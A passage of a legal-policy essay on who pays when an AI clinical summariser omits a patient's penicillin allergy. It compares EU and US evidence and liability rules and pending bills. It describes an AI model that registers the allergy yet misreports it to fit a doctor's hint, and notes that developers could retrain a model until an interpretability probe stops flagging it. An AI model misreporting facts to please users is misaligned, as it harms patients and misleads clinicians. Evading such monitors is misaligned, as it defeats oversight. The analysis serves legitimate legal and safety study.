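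A federal judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the company that should have kept it, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless, the judge can do no more than is needed to repair the harm, for example by letting the patient's lawyer tell the jury what happened. Judges can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that ended that autumn.

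The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will be too short for many lawsuits. A patient will have three years to bring a claim under the EU's new product liability rules, so a hospital could lawfully delete the most important evidence long before the patient sues.

Xu proposes a much fuller record. For each consequential output, the hospital would keep a digital fingerprint of the model version, a list of the documents the model retrieved, the prompt, the output, a measure of the model's confidence and a note of what the clinician did with the output. It would keep these records for as long as medical records, which Xu puts at 7 to 30 years. The developer, regulators and courts would have limited access. Xu acknowledges that hospital systems lack the shared data standards this needs and that storage would be expensive.

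To protect privacy, Xu would, where feasible, log which fields of the patient's record the software used but not their contents. That would be a mistake in the allergy case, because the log would show that the software read the allergy field but not whether the field was blank or listed penicillin. Xu would let investigators reconstruct the contents under restricted access, but they could do so only if the hospital had kept the record as it stood that day.

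### Telling the four versions apart

The logs alone can distinguish a gap in the data (version A) from an oversight (version B). If the text sent to the model listed a penicillin allergy, the assistant was not filling a gap, so version A is wrong. If the text didn't list one, the assistant can't have overlooked the entry or misreported it (version C). An expert should search the whole text, since an old discharge letter might mention a reaction to amoxicillin even if the allergy field is blank. If the allergy appears nowhere in the text, the hospital's records should show whether its software dropped the entry or nobody made one.

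The logs also help distinguish version B from version C, because C requires the doctor to have hinted that no allergy was expected. If there was no hint, an oversight is the better explanation. If there was one, the claimant can test its effect by rerunning the prompt with and without it, which requires only ordinary access to the same version of the product.

Proving that the model registered the allergy and then misreported it takes more evidence. The best evidence would be written reasoning that mentions the penicillin entry, or another part of the same output that avoids penicillins. Without either, the patient would need access to the weights and a probe that works on this kind of statement. If the patient can't get them, a court may never learn whether the case was B or C, although it will still know that the assistant had the allergy in its input and left it out.

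The developer will probably resist giving access to the weights by arguing that they are a trade secret. A judge could let an expert run the tests on the developer's premises under a confidentiality order, as courts do with source code in software disputes. Federal rules limit evidence requests to those proportionate to the case. If the patient claims only negligence and a design defect, a judge could reasonably refuse access, because the difference between an oversight and a knowing falsehood would hardly affect the result. A patient who claims fraud has a better reason to request access, but would have to persuade the court to attribute the model's knowledge to a company.

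**C or D?** To detect the suppression in version D, an expert could give the assistant 100 charts that list allergies, with no hints. If the assistant omitted the allergy in 3 of them before an update and in 60 afterwards, the update is almost certainly responsible. But the test can't show whether the vendor made the change to spare doctors trivial alerts or to hide a fault. For that, the patient needs the request for the change, the instructions or training examples that produced it, the test results the vendor saw before release, and testimony from the people involved.

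A probe can't identify the vendor's motive. Mukherjee and Chang treat a system's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. Their approach suits version D better because most of the evidence is in the vendor's files.

The patient may not get all of these files. A company can withhold confidential requests for legal advice. Many states protect a hospital's internal peer reviews, and federal law protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization. These rules generally don't protect the original logs or medical records.

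### Would an American court accept a probe reading?

A patient who wants to use a probe needs an expert to explain it. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence then requires the patient's side to show that four things are more likely than not true:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
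4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The rule still applies when the expert uses AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, confirmed this in a May report.

Judges assess the reliability of an expert's method partly with the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible, and a method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

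Probes do well on the first factor, because researchers can test them on thousands of labeled statements. Perrier argues, correctly, that the error rate courts ask about can be measured for AI systems with standard statistics, such as accuracy on data the system has not seen. But the rate has to be relevant to the case. In the hidden-habit experiments, the same kind of probe caught from 5% to 94% of false denials, and none of those denials concerned medical summaries. Researchers also have no agreed standard for training a probe or choosing its threshold. An expert who tried several thresholds and reported only the one that favored the client could easily mislead a jury.

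Showing that a probe can detect a hint's influence doesn't show that it can detect knowledge. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large. A developer would certainly argue that the gap between influence and knowledge is too large.

In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of evidence from a similar technique used on people. A psychologist accused of health care fraud had offered brain scans as evidence that he had not meant to defraud anyone. Laboratory studies had reported good accuracy, but nobody knew the error rate in real life, and scientists had not generally accepted the method.

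A probe has one large advantage over a brain scan, which is that an expert can measure its error rate by running the same model on thousands of similar charts, whereas nobody can put a defendant through the same decision thousands of times. To measure that rate, the expert would need examples in which the model had definitely registered an allergy and misreported it, and would have to identify them without using the probe.

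As of late 2026, a federal judge would probably exclude a probe reading offered as proof that the assistant knew about the allergy. Reruns are much more likely to be admitted because a jury can understand them and the developer can repeat them. Most malpractice claims are in state court, as are Winters's and several of the other lawsuits against OpenAI. Many states follow the federal *Daubert* standard or something close to it. California courts ask whether scientists generally accept a new scientific technique, which could be an even harder test for a probe to pass.

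### Evidence from an AI without an expert

Suppose the patient's lawyer asks the assistant why it left out the penicillin allergy, and it answers that it wanted to match the doctor's expectation. The lawyer prints the answer and offers it to the court. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, because no expert is testifying.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's example was a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concluded that a physician had missed a diagnosis. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. The published version applied Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. After the comments, the committee narrowed the wording to artificial intelligence, added a duty to notify the other side, and ordinarily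 required an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The revised rule would let judges accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

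The note attached to the revised draft is still a good guide to how a judge might assess a probe. It recommends asking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

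Access to the model could matter most when a developer offers its own probe reading to show that the model did not lie. A patient whose expert can't run the same test should object.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the hearsay rules to statements by AI, according to the abstract of his article in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Those rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it was true. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach would make the assistant's explanation inadmissible unless an exception applied. It wouldn't keep out the original allergy line, because the patient offers it as something the assistant wrote and says it was false.

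### The European Union's alternative

The EU has made this kind of proof much less important. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires a patient to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. The directive covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

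The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but it was corrected in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. An update that suppressed allergy warnings could well meet this test.

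A patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the developer otherwise handed over a very large volume of logs.

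This power covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a patient who sues only the developer may need another way to get the hospital's logs. European data protection law gives patients a right to a copy of their personal data. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's highest court held that patients can get a first copy of their medical records for free, even if they want it for a lawsuit.

The directive also tells courts to presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove.

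| What the court presumes | When | How it might apply to the allergy case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | It refuses to produce the log of the summary |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The assistant is a medical device and fails a safety requirement |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury | The summary contradicts the chart |
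| Causation | The product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect | A patient with an unreported penicillin allergy reacts to amoxicillin |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that the presumed fact is likely | Nobody can explain why the model wrote the line |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one applies only if the difficulty remains after disclosure, and the patient still has to show that a defect or causation is likely. In an American civil case that would be close to full proof, but German courts, for instance, normally require the judge to be convinced, so "likely" is a lower standard there. Under the directive's preamble, a patient who relies on this presumption doesn't have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics.

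The first presumption is stronger than its American counterpart because the patient doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to hide anything. It may not help the patient if the developer lawfully deleted the log before the claim, since the developer would no longer have the log at its disposal. The patient could then rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty.

### Why the model's knowledge may never come up

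A patient suing under the directive can show that the chart listed a penicillin allergy, that the summary reported no allergies and that a reaction followed. The argument is the same whether the assistant overlooked the entry or misreported it, because in both cases the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. The developer could not rebut this argument by proving that the model missed the allergy by mistake, since that would only explain how the product failed.

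The claim in Version A is less certain, because the chart contained no allergy to contradict. The patient would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a blank field to stay blank in the summary. That seems a strong argument, and it doesn't involve the model's knowledge either.

The developer's own knowledge also matters little. It can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, regardless of what its staff knew. Published research on fabrication and sycophancy makes this defense unlikely to succeed. A developer can also normally escape liability for a defect that probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software or an update within its control, as in version D.

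Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the injury, such as the doctor's, doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The doctor's hint in version C therefore matters only if the developer later tries to recover money from the doctor or hospital under national law. Contract terms can't limit the patient's claim. The hospital is liable under the directive mainly if it counts as a manufacturer, for example because it built the assistant for its own use.

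The directive provides for compensation but not punishment. A patient who wants to prove fraud, or a prosecutor who wants to punish a vendor, still needs evidence of what people knew.

### Which countries are ready?

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. By September 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs and twelve other member states had prepared drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed seven others that had not yet published a draft, including France, Ireland and Austria.

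Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled a vote on a new product liability law for October 8 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria published a draft and took comments until November 12, but its parliament still had no government bill on December 4 (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

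If Austria misses the deadline, a patient there can't simply rely on the directive against a software company, because a directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws may also differ despite the directive's general ban on stricter or weaker rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found differences between the draft national laws on disclosure, compensation for non-financial harm and the defense for undiscoverable defects, and warned that claimants may choose to sue in the most favorable country. Whether the court sees the log in the allergy patient's case could depend on national disclosure rules.

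The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would also have made it easier to prove that someone had been careless with AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. The European Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work program because agreement looked unlikely, as Xu notes, and later withdrew it. A patient who sues a hospital for deploying the assistant carelessly must therefore rely on national rules of evidence, which may be less favorable to the patient than the rules for claims against the developer.

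## Should liability depend on the distinction at all?

Under the EU's new directive, an injured patient can receive compensation whether or not the model registered the correct information. A legislature could disregard this distinction in all its liability rules, or it could make a developer pay more when its model registered the correct information but gave a false output. The choice matters most in versions B and C of the allergy case. The patient has the same reaction in both, but the model registered the penicillin entry only in C.

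### The case for ignoring what the model knew

Compensation is meant to cover the patient's losses, and the hospital bills and lost wages are the same in B and C. If compensation were higher in C, two patients with identical injuries would get different amounts because of the model's activations, which neither patient could have seen or influenced.

Some claims already fail because the claimant cannot prove what went wrong inside a machine. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a patient blamed his injuries on a surgical robot that malfunctioned during his prostate operation. The court refused to hear testimony from a physician who had experience with robotic surgery but lacked technical knowledge of this robot, and the patient lost. A patient who had to prove what a language model represented internally would need an even rarer expert and access to the model's weights, and would receive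 no compensation in the meantime.

Legal claims that require proof of knowledge already give developers a reason not to look for false outputs, and a rule based on the model's knowledge would also give them a reason not to use probes. Suppose a developer runs a probe on a million honest summaries, and the probe wrongly flags 2% of them. The developer now has 20,000 records that look like evidence of lying, while a competitor that never built a probe has none. Developers can therefore shape the record that courts will later use to judge the medical advice they designed. Alex Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, calls a related problem "algorithmic defensive design".

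The rule could even make the product worse. If C cost more than B, a developer could save money with an assistant that read charts less carefully, because a model that never registers an allergy can't knowingly misreport it. A developer could also retrain the model until the probe stopped raising alarms. Retraining might remove the false lines, or it might only change the activations so that the probe missed them.

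Supporters of the distinction can reply that the law could require every developer to test its models. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, recommends that Congress create duties to test models for unexpected capabilities and to monitor, report and respond to harms after release. Developers would then gain less by skipping the tests. This is a good answer for tests of outputs, such as leading questions about allergies, but not yet for probes, because nobody appears to have validated one on clinical notes.

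### The case for taking it into account

The right repair depends on why the assistant failed. Suppose an old discharge letter contains the only mention of a penicillin reaction, and the assistant omits the reaction. If the model overlooked the letter, the developer has to make it read long records more reliably. That repair wouldn't help if the model read the letter correctly and then deferred to the doctor.

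Opponents can answer that a developer that pays for every injury already has a reason to find the cause, and doesn't need a judge to identify it. But other vendors that use the same underlying model will learn nothing unless someone has to publish the cause. This is a better argument for detailed incident reports than for larger damages.

A more serious concern is that ordinary checking can fail when an assistant's output contradicts information it holds. Suppose doctors check nine in ten of the lines that surprise them, but only one in ten of the lines they expected. If half of the assistant's oversights are surprising, doctors will catch about half of all oversights. They will catch only a tenth of the false lines that follow their own hints, because those lines are never surprising. Asking the assistant to confirm its answer may not help much either, because the hint is still in the conversation.

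This difference in danger is real, but a court could measure it without knowing what the model represented. Xu's test for a "clinically deceptive hallucination" already does this, using the clinician's time, the complexity of the text and the reference sources at hand. However, Xu excludes mere omissions, so the test would not cover an assistant that detected the penicillin entry and silently left out the allergy section. An omission can be harder to catch than an invented guideline, which a doctor can look up.

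The remaining argument is about deterrence. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that if a wrongdoer can sometimes escape liability, total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. If the harm is $400,000 and that probability is one in four, damages should be $1.6 million. Falsehoods that fit what the reader expects probably go unnoticed more often, which would justify larger awards for them, even though blaming a model does not deter it.

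But the formula depends on how often the company escapes liability, and the company also escapes when nobody notices a fabrication. A larger award also has to change somebody's behavior, which it can do if people at the company knew about the problem or avoided finding out. It does much less if they tested carefully and found nothing.

### Safe harbors for developers who test and disclose

A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets conditions set in advance, so it could remove part of the incentive not to look. Xu proposes one for software that makes recommendations for a clinician to approve. The developer would have to meet all eight of these conditions:

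1. Publish how often the product produces clinically deceptive hallucinations.
2. Link its answers to sources that a reader can verify.
3. Keep an audit trail.
4. Comply with the applicable device or AI rules.
5. Have an independent body test the product before release.
6. Monitor it afterwards.
7. Study how clinicians use it under realistic conditions.
8. Report serious incidents and document every update.

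In return, courts would presume the product was not defective, and the patient would have to prove otherwise. Xu says this presumption should not become a complete defense until standard benchmarks for such hallucinations exist, and there are none yet.

The proposal would encourage useful work, but it puts the burden of proof back on the patient, the person least able to inspect the model. It also rewards the developer for meeting conditions that may not prevent injuries. In a commentary on catastrophic risks, the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument for strict liability. It worries that a compliance standard would lead developers to ask which boxes to check instead of what would make their systems safe.

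The commentary also answers the objection that strict liability would discourage innovation: strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete. Patients and hospitals get much of the benefit of a good product, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm might withdraw an assistant that does more good than harm.

Some developers may not need a safe harbor to persuade them to be transparent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, similarly notes that better information can help claimants decide whether to sue and help defendants show that their processes were defensible. Neither point is likely to reassure a developer much if its tests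 reveal a serious fault that it can't fix quickly.

Under a narrower safe harbor, developers that test and disclose could avoid punitive damages, which are the part of their liability that depends most on what the tests found. Patients could still claim compensation, including for their hospital bills.

### Five ways to pay for the same injury

The table compares five designs. None of them requires the patient to prove what the model knew.

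| Design | Who pays the patient | What the patient must prove | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by clinicians, as now | The doctor or hospital, usually through an insurer | A competent doctor would have checked, and the check would have prevented the injury | Checking the output and documenting the check |
| Strict liability for developers | The developer | A defect caused the injury | Preventing defects, whatever their cause |
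| Common-enterprise liability | The doctor, hospital and developer as a group | The AI system caused the injury | Cooperation, if each party's share reflects its contribution |
| No-fault fund | A fund financed by a levy | The injury falls within the scheme | Fast claims, and safety only if worse products pay more |
| Negligent-falsehood standard | Whoever the legislature chooses | The system should have recognized that the statement was too likely to be false | Declining to answer when the evidence is weak |

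The present negligence rule gives doctors a good reason to check AI outputs, but it fails patients when no reasonable check would have caught the false output. It also puts little direct pressure on the developer, which could have prevented that output for every hospital at once.

Xu would make developers strictly liable to patients only when software acts without meaningful human review. If clinicians accepted more than 95% of a product's recommendations, a review would decide whether to treat it as autonomous. Xu puts record summaries in the lowest tier, where the hospital bears primary liability, on the assumption that clinicians substantially rework a summary before acting on it. The doctor who prescribed amoxicillin relied on one line without reworking the summary, so a tier based on what software is supposed to do could direct the claim at the wrong defendant.

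In *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022), Benny Chan proposes treating physicians, hospitals and manufacturers as one enterprise that is strictly liable for injuries from clinical AI. The patient could recover damages without working out which of them was at fault. Chan argues that this would favor compensation and give all three strong incentives to take care.

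Whether shared liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent injuries depends on how the liable parties divide the damages. Suppose a developer could spend $400,000 to prevent $900,000 of expected injuries. If the three parties always pay equal shares, the developer saves only $300,000 by preventing them, so it has no financial reason to act. Shares based on each party's contribution to the injury would solve this but would revive the dispute over what went wrong, though the companies would have that dispute among themselves after the patient had been paid.

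In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) instead propose making the hospital broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system, provided it can get the information it needs. They favor this partly because the same AI can perform very differently from one hospital to another, which a distant developer may not notice. Access to information is essential for language models, since a hospital can't correct a tendency that the vendor knows about but doesn't disclose.

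The usual American model for a no-fault fund is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986. It pays awards from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A table lists recognized injuries and the period in which each must appear, and a claimant whose injury matches the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The program caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, and claimants generally have to apply to it before suing a manufacturer.

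A levy on AI summaries could be small. The real injury rate is unknown, but if one in a million summaries led to an injury costing $300,000, the levy would be 30 cents a summary, plus administration. The table of injuries used for vaccines would be harder to copy, because a vaccine has a fairly short list of recognized side effects, while a false line in a record can lead to almost any injury. An AI fund would therefore still have to investigate many claims individually.

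Xu objects that a pure no-fault scheme may weaken developers' incentive to make their products safe. A flat levy would have this problem, because a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one. Charging more for products with more successful claims would help, although a new product would have no claims history on which to base its levy.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to recognize this. They chose this standard partly because it is easier to assess than lying, which requires judging intent. The standard can also rise as AI improves.

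Versions B and C clearly fail the test because the chart contradicts the summary. Whether version A fails depends on what counts as unacceptable. If one in ten patients with a blank allergy field has a drug allergy, "no known drug allergies" is 90% likely to be true. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a model should write it at 90% confidence only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than nine times the reward for a right one. The harm from missing a penicillin allergy is surely more than nine times the benefit of a correct entry, so version A fails too.

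Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the institutions that judge what is true. The risk is smaller for claims about a patient's allergies than for public controversies, but some medical questions are also politically contested. The standard also doesn't specify who should pay, so a legislature would have to combine it with one of the other designs, perhaps by using it to define a defect.

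### Ignoring knowledge for compensation and using it for penalties

A middle course would compensate patients regardless of what the model knew, but consider that knowledge when deciding on penalties, reporting and product withdrawal. The vaccine program already makes a similar division. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer knew anything. If a claimant later sues, a manufacturer that complied with federal requirements is generally safe from punitive damages unless it committed fraud or intentionally withheld safety information from the government.

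New Zealand sharply separates compensation from punishment. Its public accident scheme compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment and bars most lawsuits for compensation, but it allows claims for exemplary damages, which punish the defendant. In *Couch v Attorney-General* (2010), the country's Supreme Court limited these damages to defendants who intended the harm or consciously ran the risk of causing it.

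Nobody appears to have proposed this exact arrangement for clinical AI. Xu comes close by separating the patient's claim from the later division of responsibility among companies, though mainly for autonomous systems. The rest of this subsection is an inference from these precedents and the evidence on probes.

For penalties, what people at the company knew would matter. The model's own state would matter more to a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a product, because fixing one field may cure a fabrication, but a model that misreports an allergy to agree with a doctor may do the same with a test result. The regulator doesn't need proof that any particular sentence was a knowing falsehood. Suppose a probe has flagged about 2% of an assistant's summaries for months, and then flags 80 of the first 1,000 after an update. Chance alone would rarely push the count much above 30, so something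 has changed. The update might only have changed the writing style, so the regulator should ask for reruns with and without hints before ordering a recall.

Developers might still hide what they find, because a report to a regulator can become evidence in a lawsuit. In aviation, federal law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, although the underlying facts remain available. Congress could similarly protect probe results that a developer submits promptly, while leaving the logs and outputs available to the patient. Patients seeking punitive damages would lose some evidence under this rule, so the protection should not cover a developer that first concealed the problem.

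Arguments about knowledge would still affect what some patients receive, because a lawyer who can threaten punitive damages has a stronger position in settlement talks. Judges could reduce the delay by deciding compensation first and hearing the evidence on punishment afterwards.

### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not make them liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

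The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, comes closest to settling the allergy case. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken "all possible care". Under the bill, unexpected behaviors count as part of a product's design, so the developer in version C could not argue that it never designed the assistant to defer to doctors.

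Under the bill, only people's knowledge affects liability, and only for some claims. A patient claiming inadequate warnings would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. For some design claims, the court could infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident.

The hospital would usually drop out of the federal case if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the hospital had substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it. Malpractice claims would probably survive, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

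The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This could help chatbot users more than hospital patients, who usually agree to no terms with the developer. Chua, McMahon and Kos (2026), in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, report that OpenAI's terms cap its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, while Anthropic's use $100 or six months' fees. They conclude that consumers bear almost all the risk of errors. (Kos is chief medical officer of Heidi Health, which sells an AI scribe.)

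The SAFE AI Act is a broader safety bill for the most advanced models. Its outline includes incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a fuller discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The patient is plausibly a third party, but a court might not consider a false line in a summary an "action". The provision fits Version D even less well, because the vendor intended the suppression.

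| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it would do about liability |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025, no reported vote | Make developers strictly liable for defective AI |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025, no reported vote | Shield developers that disclose how they trained and specified their models |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft from March 2026 | Impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
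| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft from October 2026 | Make developers liable for harm by AI agents, even if they took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes nearly the opposite approach to the AI LEAD Act. VentureBeat (2025) describes the RISE Act as the first stand-alone bill to pair a liability shield with a transparency mandate. The shield would protect developers of AI that professionals such as doctors use in their work, but not if the developers were reckless or committed willful misconduct. To be compensated, a patient would therefore have to prove that the doctor was careless or that the developer was at least reckless.

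Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on deployers as well as developers, according to Stone (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Like the SAFE AI Act, the CLAIM Act may not cover an assistant that only writes summaries.

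None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees had approved 11 other AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

States could act sooner. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published two model state bills. Its strict-liability bill (2026) covers only catastrophic harms, so it would not help a single patient who had an allergic reaction. Its product-liability bill (2026) would treat the company behind an advanced model as its manufacturer and void contracts that shift that company's liability to other businesses. Courts deciding whether the model was defective would consider rigorous testing before release, which would give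 the developer a reason to look for problems like the one in version C.
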